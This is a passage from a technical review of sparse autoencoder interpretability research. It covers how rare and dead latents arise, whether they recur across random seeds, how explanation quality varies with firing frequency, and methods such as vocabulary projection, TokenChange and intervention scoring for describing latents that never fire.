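Gao and colleagues tested their dictionary of 16 million latents on 61 classification tasks, such as identifying a text's sentiment or language, and measured how well the best single latent did on each. Latents for these common concepts began to develop only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the way through training. Latents for rare concepts presumably took longer.

Newer evidence suggests that a dictionary can become good at reconstructing activations long before its latents settle. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with versions trained on 500 million. It paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the 500-million-token version, and counted a strict match if the encoder and decoder directions both matched the same counterpart with a cosine similarity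 above 0.7. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that limits the number of active latents across a whole batch of tokens instead of for each token.

| Training tokens | Strict matches, BatchTopK | Strict matches, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Explanation scores did not reflect the difference. In one ReLU dictionary, the average score was 0.70 after 5 million tokens and 0.71 after 500 million. But the explanations could change completely. One latent responded to medical topics after 5 million tokens, and its counterpart in the longer run responded to mathematical expressions and code. These dictionaries had at most 65,536 latents, and Ghosh and colleagues did not separate rare latents from common ones. But a rare latent in a long training run may fire about as many times as a common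 latent in a short one, so a good score does not rule out that a rare latent is undertrained.

The most direct sign that a latent is undertrained is that its direction is still changing when training ends. A researcher can compare the latent's encoder and decoder directions across the last two saved checkpoints, and collect examples that activate it in each. If the examples differ, an explanation may be accurate for the final dictionary but describe a pattern that further training would have replaced.

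### Artefacts of training

Some rare latents do not seem to represent any concept. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fired extremely rarely, separate from the rest of their dictionary. Neel Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) reports the same phenomenon. More than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, a looser limit than the one token in 50,000 used for rare latents. Nearly all of these had almost the same encoder direction, although their decoder directions differed, and 95% of them fired at once on one input. Nanda could not interpret the shared direction. It appeared again when he trained with another random seed, which he took as evidence that it reflected something real about the model.

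A February 2024 post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread traces the shared direction to a bias that the 2023 autoencoders subtracted from the neuron activations before applying the encoder. For a neuron that is almost always close to zero, the result is nearly the same number on every token, so an encoder weight on that neuron adds a nearly constant amount to the latent's value. With the right sign, the weight works like an extra negative bias. Whenever training pushed a latent to fire less, it increased these weights as well as lowering the latent's actual bias. Every latent received the same nearly constant inputs, so the encoder directions became similar.

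This also suggests why the direction recurred with another seed. The model determines which neurons are nearly silent, so each new autoencoder would use the same ones. Such a latent could also remain barely alive for a long time, because it fires too rarely for training to update it often.

Gao and colleagues found no separate low-frequency cluster in their TopK dictionaries for GPT-2. TopK has no L1 penalty, and they trained on the residual stream, the running total passed between a model's layers, instead of on neurons. The cluster reported in 2023 may therefore not exist in most newer dictionaries, but a researcher can easily check for a similar one by comparing the encoder directions of all rare latents and counting how many fire on the same tokens. If hundreds of latents share an encoder direction and fire together, explaining each one would produce hundreds of versions of the same explanation.

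### Whether rare latents recur with another seed

If a latent represents something real, one might expect it to reappear when the autoencoder is retrained with another random seed. Paulo and Belrose tested how often latents reappear, using nine autoencoders for Pythia 160M, each with 32,768 latents and trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Under the strict matching rule that Ghosh and colleagues later adopted, 42% of latents matched between two seeds, and about 35% of the latents in one autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, 30% matched between seeds. On Pythia, the proportion that matched was lower in wider autoencoders and higher in those trained for longer. If the effect of width continues, an even smaller proportion of latents would match between a million-latent dictionary and a retrained copy.

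Rarity is a poor guide to whether a latent will recur in other autoencoders. In one of the nine autoencoders, the latents that fired least often over ten million tokens recurred in none of the others, and those that fired most often recurred in all of them, but few latents were at either extreme. Among the rest, many latents without a match fired more often than latents that all nine autoencoders shared.

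Latents that don't recur in another run can still be easy to explain. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. Its closest counterpart in another run responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages.

In a larger study of latents that fail to recur, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and measured how often each latent had a counterpart with a similar decoder direction in the other runs. About 52% of latents recurred in at least 95% of runs, while about 10%, which they call unstable, recurred in at most 5%. Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, against 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to surface patterns such as fragments of words. But 0.18% is about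 90 times the limit for rare latents, so these results may not apply to them.

Individual unstable latents rarely recurred across runs, but a subspace calculated from the unstable latents of one run also fitted those of other runs well. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that runs with different seeds often divide the same region of activation space in different ways. They reproduced the effect with artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features shared a two-dimensional plane. Latents for those 20 recurred only about 25% of the time, while latents for the other 80 recurred almost always.

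As training grew from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable latents fell and then levelled off at about 8%. Undertraining can therefore explain why some latents fail to recur, but probably not why all of them do.

Chance may also affect which rare concepts get their own latent. At the threshold frequency that Templeton and colleagues found, only half of the concepts have one. If chance decides which half, a latent for one of these concepts would recur in only half of retrained dictionaries, even though the concept is real, and latents for rarer concepts would recur less often. A rare latent's failure to recur is therefore only weak evidence that it doesn't represent a real concept.

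Recurrence across training runs is stronger evidence, because it shows that a latent did not arise just from the autoencoder's random starting weights. It can also reveal a problem that explanation scores miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few latents recurred, even though explanations of the latents could have high detection scores. But recurrence does not prove that a latent represents a concept, since the uninterpretable direction in Nanda's replication also recurred.

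Testing whether the latents of a million-latent dictionary recur requires training a second dictionary. Comparing the published Gemma Scope dictionaries with each other is not a substitute, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it used the same random seed for all of them. Latents that match between those dictionaries may match partly because they started from the same random weights.

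## Testing whether rarer latents are explained better or worse

We don't yet know whether rare latents get better explanations than common ones, mainly because the published results don't cover latents that are rare enough. In the results below for million-latent dictionaries, the lowest frequency is about one token in 133,000. Ultra-rare latents fire less than a seventh as often as that.

### Why either result is plausible

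A rare latent may respond to one narrow thing, such as a single person, and narrow things are easy to name. A latent that fires on one token in ten fires in so many contexts that a short sentence can hardly cover them.

A rare latent may have no clear pattern. It had fewer updates in training, and it may be an artefact, like the latents with nearly identical encoder directions in the 2023 dictionaries. Even if it has a pattern, the explainer may see too few examples to tell where the pattern ends.

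Rare latents could also score well for an uninteresting reason: many may fire on one unusual word, which random non-activating texts almost never contain.

### How low the published results go

Four studies come closest to testing whether explanation quality varies with firing frequency. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) looks at latents that fire very often. Tian and colleagues compare firing frequency with sensitivity, the share of model-written texts that activate a latent. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) samples latents by frequency in a protein model. *SynthSAEBench* uses artificial data with known answers.

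| Study | Model | Width | Lowest frequency | Latents | Result by frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 131,000 | 1 token in 10 | fewer than 80 per dictionary | less interpretable than other latents |
| Tian and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | 1 million | 1 token in 133,000 | 2,061 | correlation of −0.06 with sensitivity |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Boltz-1 | 2,048 | about 1 residue in 20,000 | 141 | 12% passed, three bins combined |
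| *SynthSAEBench* | artificial data | 4,096 | 1 sample in 2,000 | 4,096 per dictionary | averages only |

Rajamanoharan et al. found that latents firing on more than 10% of tokens tended to be less interpretable, though this tendency was weaker in sparser dictionaries. He et al. also treated very frequent firing as a warning sign and tried to keep such latents below 2% of each dictionary. This fits the idea that narrow latents are easier to explain, but the 10% threshold is 5,000 times the cutoff for rare latents. Interpretability could easily improve as frequency falls from 10% to 0.1% and then worsen at lower frequencies.

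The same team scored far more latents than these. Five people gave 405 ratings, and Google's Gemini Flash explained and simulated 1,000 latents in each of 154 dictionaries. The main results compare types of dictionary, layers and positions in the model, not firing frequencies. *Gemma Scope* (2024) repeats these ratings, which cover only dictionaries of 131,000 latents. The team tested Gemini on the same texts it had used to write the explanations. For a rare latent with a handful of examples, this would reward an explanation that fits only those examples.

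Tian and colleagues studied much rarer latents. They sampled 10,000 latents from a million-latent dictionary and kept the 2,061 that had at least 15 examples in 2 million tokens and still fired on shortened texts. The correlation between frequency and sensitivity was −0.06, which for 2,061 latents gives a 95% confidence interval of about −0.10 to −0.02. Rarer latents were therefore probably more sensitive, but frequency accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in sensitivity. Sensitivity is also a poor substitute for an explanation score, since the correlation between the two was only 0.24. About 65% of these latents had explanation scores of at least 0.9, but Tian and colleagues did not compare those scores with frequency.

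*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sorts latents into logarithmic frequency bins, but to measure how well a classifier can predict from a text's embedding whether a latent fires, rather than how well the latent can be explained. The bins are necessary because baseline accuracy and the number of positive training examples both depend on frequency, as they do for explanation scores. In a follow-up check on 20 latents from the most and least predictable tenths, explanation quality did not differ significantly between the two groups. With so few latents, only a difference of about 0.14 or more would have been likely to show up.

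Some indirect evidence also suggests that the rarest latents score worse. Paulo and Belrose scored every latent in two dictionaries of 32,768, with an average detection score of 0.72. Latents that recurred across more random seeds had higher scores on average, and the very rarest recurred in no other seed. This evidence is weak because frequency and recurrence were only loosely related for most latents.

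Other evaluations do not show whether rarer latents are explained better or worse, because they leave rare latents out or do not separate them from common ones. *ScopeSAE* (2026) scores 100 latents per method, chosen only from those that pass an activation threshold and have enough contexts. Paulo and colleagues compared scores by layer, width and strength of activation, but not by firing frequency.

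### Low-frequency latents in a protein model

Jedryszek and Crook studied Boltz-1, an open model that predicts protein structures. A residue, one amino acid in a protein's chain, plays the role of a token. Their dictionary has 2,048 latents, with 256 active on each residue. They ran it on 196,175 residues from SwissProt, a curated protein database, and counted a latent as firing only where it reached 60% of its maximum activation.

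One study tested whether latents that recur across random seeds are more often interpretable, so that researchers could evaluate the promising ones first. An initial comparison of the most and least stable latents at matched firing frequencies found no difference, but the matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent was crisply interpretable. A broader sample did show a correlation, though latents for single amino acids, which are both stable and easy to interpret, partly accounted for it.

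They then sampled 50 latents from each of three frequency bins between the 20th and 60th percentiles. They removed latents that fire almost everywhere or in fewer than ten proteins, which left 141. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did intruder detection on these, picking the odd one out among five stretches of 33 residues. In 5,640 trials, typically about 42 per latent, it was right 34% of the time, against 20% for guessing. It reached the 50% accuracy that Jedryszek and Crook required for a pass on 17 latents, or 12%.

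A pass rate of 12% is higher than "almost none", so lower-frequency latents seem to have been more interpretable in this model. But this is weak evidence about frequency, because Jedryszek and Crook chose the band after seeing the earlier result and reported one pass rate for all three bins. Separate rates would not have helped much, because each bin had about 47 latents, and reliably distinguishing 12% from 20% takes about 330 per bin.

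Claude, the judge, was probably finding latents that respond to one amino acid, and the prompt encouraged this by telling it to consider the amino acid's identity first. A simple rule that looked only at which amino acids the latent had marked was right 36% of the time, slightly more often than Claude, and 16 of the 17 passing latents also passed under this rule. In 150 trials where the intruder's most common marked amino acid matched that of the other examples, Claude's accuracy fell to 15%, no better than guessing.

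For each latent, Jedryszek and Crook calculated what share of the residues it fires on are its most common amino acid. This simple measure worked better than stability for finding interpretable latents. The 25 latents with a share of at least 50% included 14 of the 17 that passed evaluation, while those with a stability of at least 0.5 included nine.

Even so, some of the latents were highly specific. Ten of the 17 fired strongly on their preferred amino acid only in certain contexts. One fired on a histidine in a short motif found in kinases, a family of enzymes. It detected nine of the 23 copies of the motif in the sample, and the places where it fired were 114 times as likely to be at the motif as histidines in general. Jedryszek and Crook also had Claude describe each latent and checked the descriptions against protein annotations. The annotations supported what the descriptions said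 about context for nine of the ten context-dependent latents, but for only two of the six others that they could test. So a latent that fires in few places can have a precise and correct explanation.

These findings may not carry over to language models. The average latent in this dictionary is at least slightly active on one residue in eight, so "low frequency" here means something very different from one token in a million. The simplest latents are also among the most common in a protein model, but may be among the rarest in a language model. A latent that fires on every occurrence of one amino acid is always common, because even tryptophan, the rarest of the 20 standard amino acids, makes up about one residue in 85. In language, a latent that fires on every occurrence of an unusual surname can be ultra-rare.

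### A benchmark with known answers

SynthSAEBench avoids some of these problems by building its own activations. It adds together 16,384 known feature directions, each of which fires with its own probability, from 40% of samples down to 0.05%. Some features are correlated, and some can fire only when a broader "parent" feature fires. SynthSAEBench then trains dictionaries of 4,096 latents on 200 million samples, matches each latent to the feature with the most similar direction, and measures how well the latent's firings predict the feature's.

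The best type of dictionary had an average F1 of about 0.88. Supervised classifiers reached 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features, so most of the information was present in the activations. There is no text to explain, but the result suggests a limit on explanations. Because F1 is the same whether the latent predicts the feature or the feature predicts the latent, a perfect explanation of the matched feature would describe the latent with an average F1 of only about 0.88.

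The benchmark could show whether this limit is lower for rare features, but the published scores are averages over all latents. Its rarest features also fire on about one sample in 2,000, which is 25 times the frequency cutoff for rare latents and 500 times the cutoff for ultra-rare ones. A researcher could add features that fire once in a million samples. Giving each of them 10,000 firings in training would take 10 billion samples, or about 12 to 17 hours on one GPU at the speed reported for dictionaries of 4,096 latents. Rare features would probably need a wider dictionary, which would take longer to train.

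In some of the sparsest dictionaries, latents that counted as dead still fired occasionally, even though none of the true features was rare (each fired about 500 times or more per million samples). The researchers suspect that training had settled on a poor solution, which supports the view that some rare latents are just noise.

### Single-token latents and other confounders

A comparison by frequency can mislead if rare and common latents differ in other ways. The most obvious risk is that more of the rare ones respond to a single token. Suppose single-token latents score 0.95 on average and all others score 0.70, whatever their frequency. If 5% of common latents and 40% of rare latents are single-token, the average is 0.71 for common latents and 0.80 for rare ones. Rare latents would appear easier to explain, but only because more of them are single-token.

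*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) detects single-token latents using the 20 tokens that activate each latent most strongly. It measures, among other things, how sharply the top token dominates and what share of the 20 are forms of the same word. A deliberately strict threshold flags 1.48% of latents in GPT-2 small dictionaries with 24,576 latents per layer.

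The share could be larger in wider dictionaries. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports an experiment that ran every token in the vocabulary through a model on its own and recorded which latents fired strongly. The wider the dictionary, the fewer tokens activated each latent. Running tokens individually is also a useful test for ultra-rare latents, which may not have 20 firings to rank, but it can miss latents that need some context.

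Researchers can compare rare and common latents of the same type by adapting two measures from the protein study. Token precision is the share of a latent's firings that are on the token it fires on most often, and token recall is the share of that token's occurrences on which the latent fires. A latent for an unusual surname would be high on both. The "draft" latent, which fires only when the word means cold air, would have high precision but low recall. A latent for labour disputes in general would have low precision. Sorting latents this way is better than removing the single-token ones, since a latent for a rare name may be exactly what a researcher hopes to find.

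Activation strength can also bias the comparison. Strong firings are easier to recognise, as Paulo and Belrose found when they did intruder detection themselves. If an evaluation uses each latent's ten strongest examples, these are the top 0.01% for a latent with 100,000 firings but the top half for one with 20, which would give the common latent an unfair advantage. Rare latents could also score slightly worse only because the explainer has fewer examples to work from.

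### A test that would settle the question

A conclusive test would use a single million-latent dictionary, with the same explainer, judge and prompts for every latent. Van der Ben and colleagues found that choices in the scoring pipeline account for most of the variance in explanation scores, so changing them between frequency bins could hide any effect of frequency.

The researcher first runs 1 billion tokens through the model to measure how often each latent fires, then draws latents at random from bins that each span a factor of ten in frequency. The researcher takes the examples from a second sample of tokens. If the same sample were used for both, latents that happened to fire unusually often in it would be placed in too high a bin and would also have more examples.

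Every latent gets the same number of activating texts, 10 for explaining and 20 for scoring, all from separate documents. For a 95% chance of finding 30 such documents, the second sample has to be large enough to contain about 40 of them on average. The table shows how much text this takes for the rarest latents in each bin.

| Firing frequency | Tokens needed, no bursts | Tokens needed, bursts of ten |
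|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 400,000 | 4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 4 million | 40 million |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 40 million | 400 million |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million | 400 million | 4 billion |

The two samples total 5 billion tokens, 4 billion of them for examples. At 16,000 tokens per second, one GPU would need about three and a half days to process them.

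Half of the activating texts should come from the stronger half of each latent's firings and half from the weaker half. The judge also sees 20 random non-activating texts and 20 hard negatives, half of which contain the latent's most common token. If the latent fires on every occurrence of that token, no such hard negatives exist, and the researcher should record this rather than substitute easier texts. The main score is the balanced accuracy on activating texts and hard negatives. The researcher should report the score on random texts separately.

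The number of latents per bin depends on how much scores vary. If σ is the standard deviation of true scores between latents, *s* is the standard error of one latent's score, and δ is the difference between two bins, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\sigma^2+s^2)}{\delta^2}$$

latents in each bin. The middle half of detection scores in Paulo and colleagues' tests ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, which suggests a σ of about 0.16. For an accuracy of 0.75, *s* is about 0.07 with 40 texts and 0.03 with 200.

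| Difference in average score | Latents per bin, 40 texts each | Latents per bin, 200 texts each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 50 | 40 |
| 0.05 | 190 | 170 |
| 0.03 | 530 | 460 |
| 0.02 | 1,190 | 1,040 |

Using five times as many texts per latent reduces the number of latents needed by only about an eighth, so having few examples of each rare latent is not a serious obstacle as long as there are enough rare latents to sample. With 500 latents in each of the four bins, the test could detect a difference of about 0.03 between two bins, or a steady trend of 0.01 per factor of ten in frequency. If 300 latents in each bin respond to more than one token, the test could detect a difference of about 0.04 among those. Scores on hard negatives may vary more than scores on random texts, so a pilot with 50 latents per bin should check the value of σ.

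Judging is cheap by comparison. Scoring 2,000 latents on 60 texts each would cost about $7 with Llama 3.1 70B or $66 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at the prices Paulo and colleagues give. Five rounds of intruder detection per latent would add about $50 at the price Jedryszek and Crook paid.

Each bin should also include some latents that fire on every occurrence of one word, as a check on the judge. Jedryszek and Crook found that Claude scored 17% on latents for single amino acids when it was limited to 16 output tokens, which made the latents look uninterpretable. Raising the limit to 512 tokens raised the score to 97%.

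The researcher must also count the latents with fewer than 30 documents. Suppose common latents average 0.74, and 300 of the 500 latents in the rarest bin average 0.78, while the other 200 have too few documents to be scored. If those 200 would have scored 0.5, the true average for the bin is 0.67, and if they would have scored 1, it is 0.87. Rare latents could therefore be explained either better or worse than common ones. With the same averages and a lowest likely score of 0.5, the researcher can rule out that rare latents are explained worse only if fewer than about 14% of the latents in the bin are unscorable.

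Different patterns in the results would point to different causes:

| Change as latents get rarer | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Scores rise on random texts but not on hard negatives | The random texts become easier to reject |
| Average scores rise, but not among latents of the same token type | More of the latents respond to a single token |
| Explanation scores fall, but intruder detection stays level | The explainer misses patterns that are there |
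| Explanation scores and intruder detection both fall | The latents are less coherent |
| Scores rise on hard negatives within each token type, and few latents are unscorable | Rare latents really are easier to explain |

Part of this question may be answerable without new scoring. Tian and colleagues have frequencies and explanation scores for 2,061 latents in a million-latent dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose have scores for about 65,000 latents in their two smaller dictionaries. Plotting score against frequency would show whether scores change with frequency among the more common latents, but not whether any trend continues for latents that fire on fewer than one token in a million.

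## Explaining latents that never fire in the sample

When a latent never fires in the sample, the explainer and the judge have no activating examples to work from, but the latent's weights still hold some information. A researcher can use its encoder row to assess whether it could fire at all, and its decoder column to describe how it would affect the model's output.

### Telling truly dead latents from missed ones

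The simplest way to check whether a latent is dead is to run the model on more text, preferably from a different source. Paulo and colleagues found that most of the latents that looked dead on web text fired on the Pile.

If a latent stays silent on the new text too, its weights can sometimes prove that it is truly dead. Let *w* be its encoder row and μ the model's average activation vector. The value that the encoder calculates for the latent has a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

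$$z(x) = \underbrace{w \cdot (\mu - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}}$$

The varying part is at most the length of *w* times the distance between *x* and μ. Suppose *w* has a length of 1, the constant part is −300, and every activation in the sample lies within 200 of the mean. The value is then at most −100 for any activation within that distance, so the latent cannot fire. If the dictionary uses a fixed threshold, the value must exceed that threshold for the latent to fire, and under TopK it must exceed the *k*-th largest value on the token. Even if this bound allows a latent to fire, the latent may still be truly dead, because realistic text may never produce an activation in the required direction.

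It also helps to record how close each silent latent came to firing. If *k* is 64 and a latent once ranked 70th, it probably fires on text outside the sample. A large gap is harder to interpret, because a latent for a rare concept could be far above the threshold when the concept occurs and far below it on all other text.

If the varying part followed a bell curve, more text would hardly help a latent far below the threshold fire, because the largest of 10 million values would lie about 5.2 standard deviations above the average and the largest of 10 billion only about 6.4. But real activations can be more extreme. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou found that the largest of 100,000 values in a layer of the protein model ESM3 was typically 8.0 standard deviations above the average, compared with 4.3 for a bell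 curve.

*Tokenized SAEs* describes a shortcut that compares each latent's encoder and decoder directions and needs no text. In one TopK dictionary, the latents whose activations never exceeded 3 formed a cluster with a cosine similarity of about 0.9. This cluster can include latents that fire weakly, so the test is better for choosing which latents to check than for concluding that they are dead.

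A program can also search for an input that activates the latent. *ContextBench* (2025), a benchmark for this task, discusses Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which finds token sequences that maximise a chosen activation but does not keep them fluent. If the sequence it finds is nonsense, we know the latent can fire, but it may not fire on any text the model would be given.

### Why some latents cannot fire

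Simon and colleagues found that many latents are dead before training begins. Suppose one position in the activation vector is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. An encoder weight of +0.01 on that position always adds about 10 to a latent's pre-activation, so the latent fires on nearly everything, while a weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the latent never fires.

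They measure the problem by the ratio of the mean activation's length to the length of the vector of standard deviations, γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖. With Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the expected share of dead latents in a newly initialised autoencoder is

$$P_{\text{ReLU}} = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P_{\text{TopK}} \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

*C* depends on the sample size and is 4.26 for 100,000 examples. The constant *t_k* reflects the competition under TopK and is 2.42 when 64 of 8,192 latents can fire. The table shows what the formulas predict for these settings.

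| γ | Dead under ReLU | Dead under TopK |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |

Across 454 model-layer combinations from language, vision, protein and genomic models, the rank correlation between γ and the share of latents dead at initialisation was 0.82 for ReLU and 0.89 for TopK.

Training can revive these latents, but slowly. A latent whose value is always negative gets no updates from the reconstruction error or the auxiliary loss, which also applies ReLU. It can recover only as the autoencoder's bias learns to subtract the mean. On AlphaFold3, the bias had captured less than 0.3% of the mean after 100,000 training steps.

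Mean-centring avoids the wait by setting the bias to the centre of the activations from the start. It cut the share of latents dead at initialisation from 83% to almost zero on ESM3, and from 98% to less than 5% on AlphaFold3. The choice of centre matters, because a few tokens with extreme activations can distort the ordinary average. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT-Large, 35% of latents were dead without centring, 88% when Simon and colleagues used the ordinary average, and none when they used the geometric median, which is less sensitive to extreme values.

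On Evo1, a genomic model, centring only reduced the share of latents dead at initialisation from 96% to 73%. Four of the 4,096 principal components held 99% of the variance, so TopK could select only latents aligned with those few directions. Rescaling all directions to equal variance left no latents dead.

Simon and colleagues could train autoencoders with no dead latents for every language model they tested, so outliers do not make dead latents inevitable. But the largest of these models had only about 400 million parameters, the dictionaries had 8,192 latents, and a latent counted as dead if it did not fire on any of 100,000 examples. These results cannot explain why 65% of the latents were dead in a 34-million-latent dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet.

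### Describing a latent by its effect on the output

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested two ways to describe a latent without activating examples. Vocabulary projection multiplies the latent's decoder column *v* by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens:

$$s = W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(v)$$

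Each token in the vocabulary gets a score. An explainer model receives the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and describes what they have in common. Computing the scores takes a single matrix multiplication, but they ignore how later layers would transform the latent's direction.

The other method, TokenChange, includes those layers. It runs 32 random prompts of 32 tokens through the model, first normally and then with the latent set to a high value. It averages the change in each token's score over all positions and gives the explainer the 20 tokens whose scores rose most and the 20 whose scores fell most. They estimate that describing every neuron in the MLP layers of Gemma 2 2B from activating examples takes about 140 times as much computation as vocabulary projection and 390 times as much as TokenChange.

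Removing a latent, another common way to study its effect, reveals nothing about a latent that never fires in the sample. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) approximates the effect of a change Δ to the activations as the average of Δ · ∇*F*, where ∇*F* is the gradient of the output being studied. Removing an inactive latent doesn't change the activations, so Δ and its effect are both zero. The researcher has to add the latent's direction to the activations instead, and the result can depend on how much of it they add.

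A description of what a latent promotes may not identify what activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied one latent that fires on sentences about competition in business and finance but promotes words about war, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". They therefore tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model writes five sentences that fit the description and five unrelated ones. The description passes if the first five activate the latent more strongly on average. In the output test, a judge reads three sets of generated text and has to pick the one generated with this latent amplified. Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The table shows the percentage of descriptions that passed each test.

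| Latents | Test | Activating examples | Vocabulary projection | TokenChange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP output | Input | 56 | 20 | 25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP output | Output | 50 | 48 | 53 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | Input | 44 | 24 | 25 |
| GPT-2, residual stream | Output | 44 | 43 | 43 |
| GPT-2, MLP output | Input | 40 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-2, MLP output | Output | 34 | 38 | 37 |

Output-based descriptions were far worse at predicting what activates these latents. But on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, the two output-based methods combined scored only 3.5 percentage points lower on the input test than the method based on activating examples.

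In a comparison of 64 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, descriptions from the decoder passed the input test 27% of the time. Descriptions from a projection of the encoder row passed at most 16% of the time, even though the encoder determines when a latent fires. With so few latents, this difference could be due to chance.

### Finding inputs for latents thought dead

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also used output-based descriptions to look for inputs that activate dead latents. They sampled 1,850 latents for Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, spread equally over the layers and over two positions in the model. For each latent, they had Google's Gemini write 150 sentences that might activate it. They also built 1,450 sequences from the tokens that the two methods had identified, some with a single token and others with up to 32 tokens combined at random. A latent counted as revived if any of the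 1,600 prompts activated it.

| Position | Revived | Share |
|---|---|---|
| MLP output | 85 | 9.1% |
| Residual stream | 491 | 62% |

The counts and percentages imply that about 1,730 latents were tested rather than 1,850, so about a third revived. Of the 576 revived latents, 423 fired on a prompt made up of the start-of-text marker and one sampled token, and only 70 fired on a sentence written by Gemini.

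The success rate partly depends on how Neuronpedia identified dead latents. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Neuronpedia uses 25,000 sequences of 128 tokens, or 3.2 million tokens. A latent that fires almost once per million tokens has a 5% chance of never firing in such a sample, even if its activations aren't clustered. Some of the revived latents were therefore probably rare rather than dead.

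Gur-Arieh and colleagues also did not report how many latents random prompts would have revived, so it is unclear how much the descriptions helped. With 1,600 attempts per latent, some latents might fire by chance. In the one-token prompts, the token comes right after the opening marker, where activations can differ from those in normal text. Paulo and colleagues discarded activations on the marker itself when explaining Gemma latents, because they had learned that Google had not trained the autoencoders on those activations.

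A fair control would test each dead latent with the same number of prompts built from another latent's tokens, and ignore any firing on the marker. For latents that revive, the researcher should then put the token that made them fire in the middle of ordinary sentences. If the latent no longer fires, it probably fired earlier because of the token's unusual position, and the prompt didn't reveal the latent's meaning.

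### Intervention scoring

Paulo and colleagues introduced intervention scoring, which measures how well an explanation describes a latent's effect on the output. For each latent, they take 40 passages of 64 tokens in which it fires and cut each passage off at the first token that activates the latent. They give ten of these prompts to the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, along with the tokens whose probabilities rise most when the latent's direction is added. They use the other 30 for scoring.

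For each scoring prompt, the model writes up to eight new tokens with the added direction and up to eight without it. The scorer, also Llama 3.1 8B, then calculates how likely the explanation *e* is as a description of each text. The score is the average difference in log probability:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(e \mid \text{text with the direction added})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(e \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

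If the explanation is "numbers" and the added direction makes the model write more numbers, the score is positive.

Strong interventions would get high scores too easily. If a researcher adds enough of almost any direction, the model may repeat one word forever, and "repeats the word 'purchase'" would be an excellent explanation. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare latents at equal strength, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's next-token probabilities without and with the intervention:

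$$\sigma = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{intervened}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

The divergence is zero if the intervention doesn't change the predictions, and grows as the predictions with and without it move apart. For each latent, they adjust the amount added until the divergence is within about 10% of a chosen value.

The two controls were a randomly initialised autoencoder with 131,072 latents and real latents with shuffled explanations. Real latents with their own explanations scored higher than both, especially with stronger interventions and in later layers. Random latents had no effects that the explainer could describe, even in late layers. Intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so some latents that are hard to explain by their inputs are easier to explain by their effects.

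None of this evidence comes from dead latents. Paulo and colleagues excluded any latent that fired on fewer than 200 of ten million tokens, and their method requires prompts in which the latent fires. If a latent never fires in the sample, a researcher could use random prompts instead, as TokenChange does. But a high score would show only that adding the direction has a describable effect, not that the model ever uses it.

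### Asking a model to describe the direction

A language model can also explain a decoder direction inserted into its own activations. In *Self-explaining SAE features*, Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024) give the model a prompt such as "What does X mean?", replace its activation at the X with the decoder direction multiplied by a scale, and take the model's answer as the explanation. The quality of the answer depends strongly on the scale, which is difficult to choose automatically. A latent's usual activation strength gives some guidance, but it is unavailable for a latent that never fires in the sample.

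Models may also need training to do this well. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), a Llama 3.1 8B that had not been trained for the task was right only 8.1% of the time when describing how removing part of its input would change its output.

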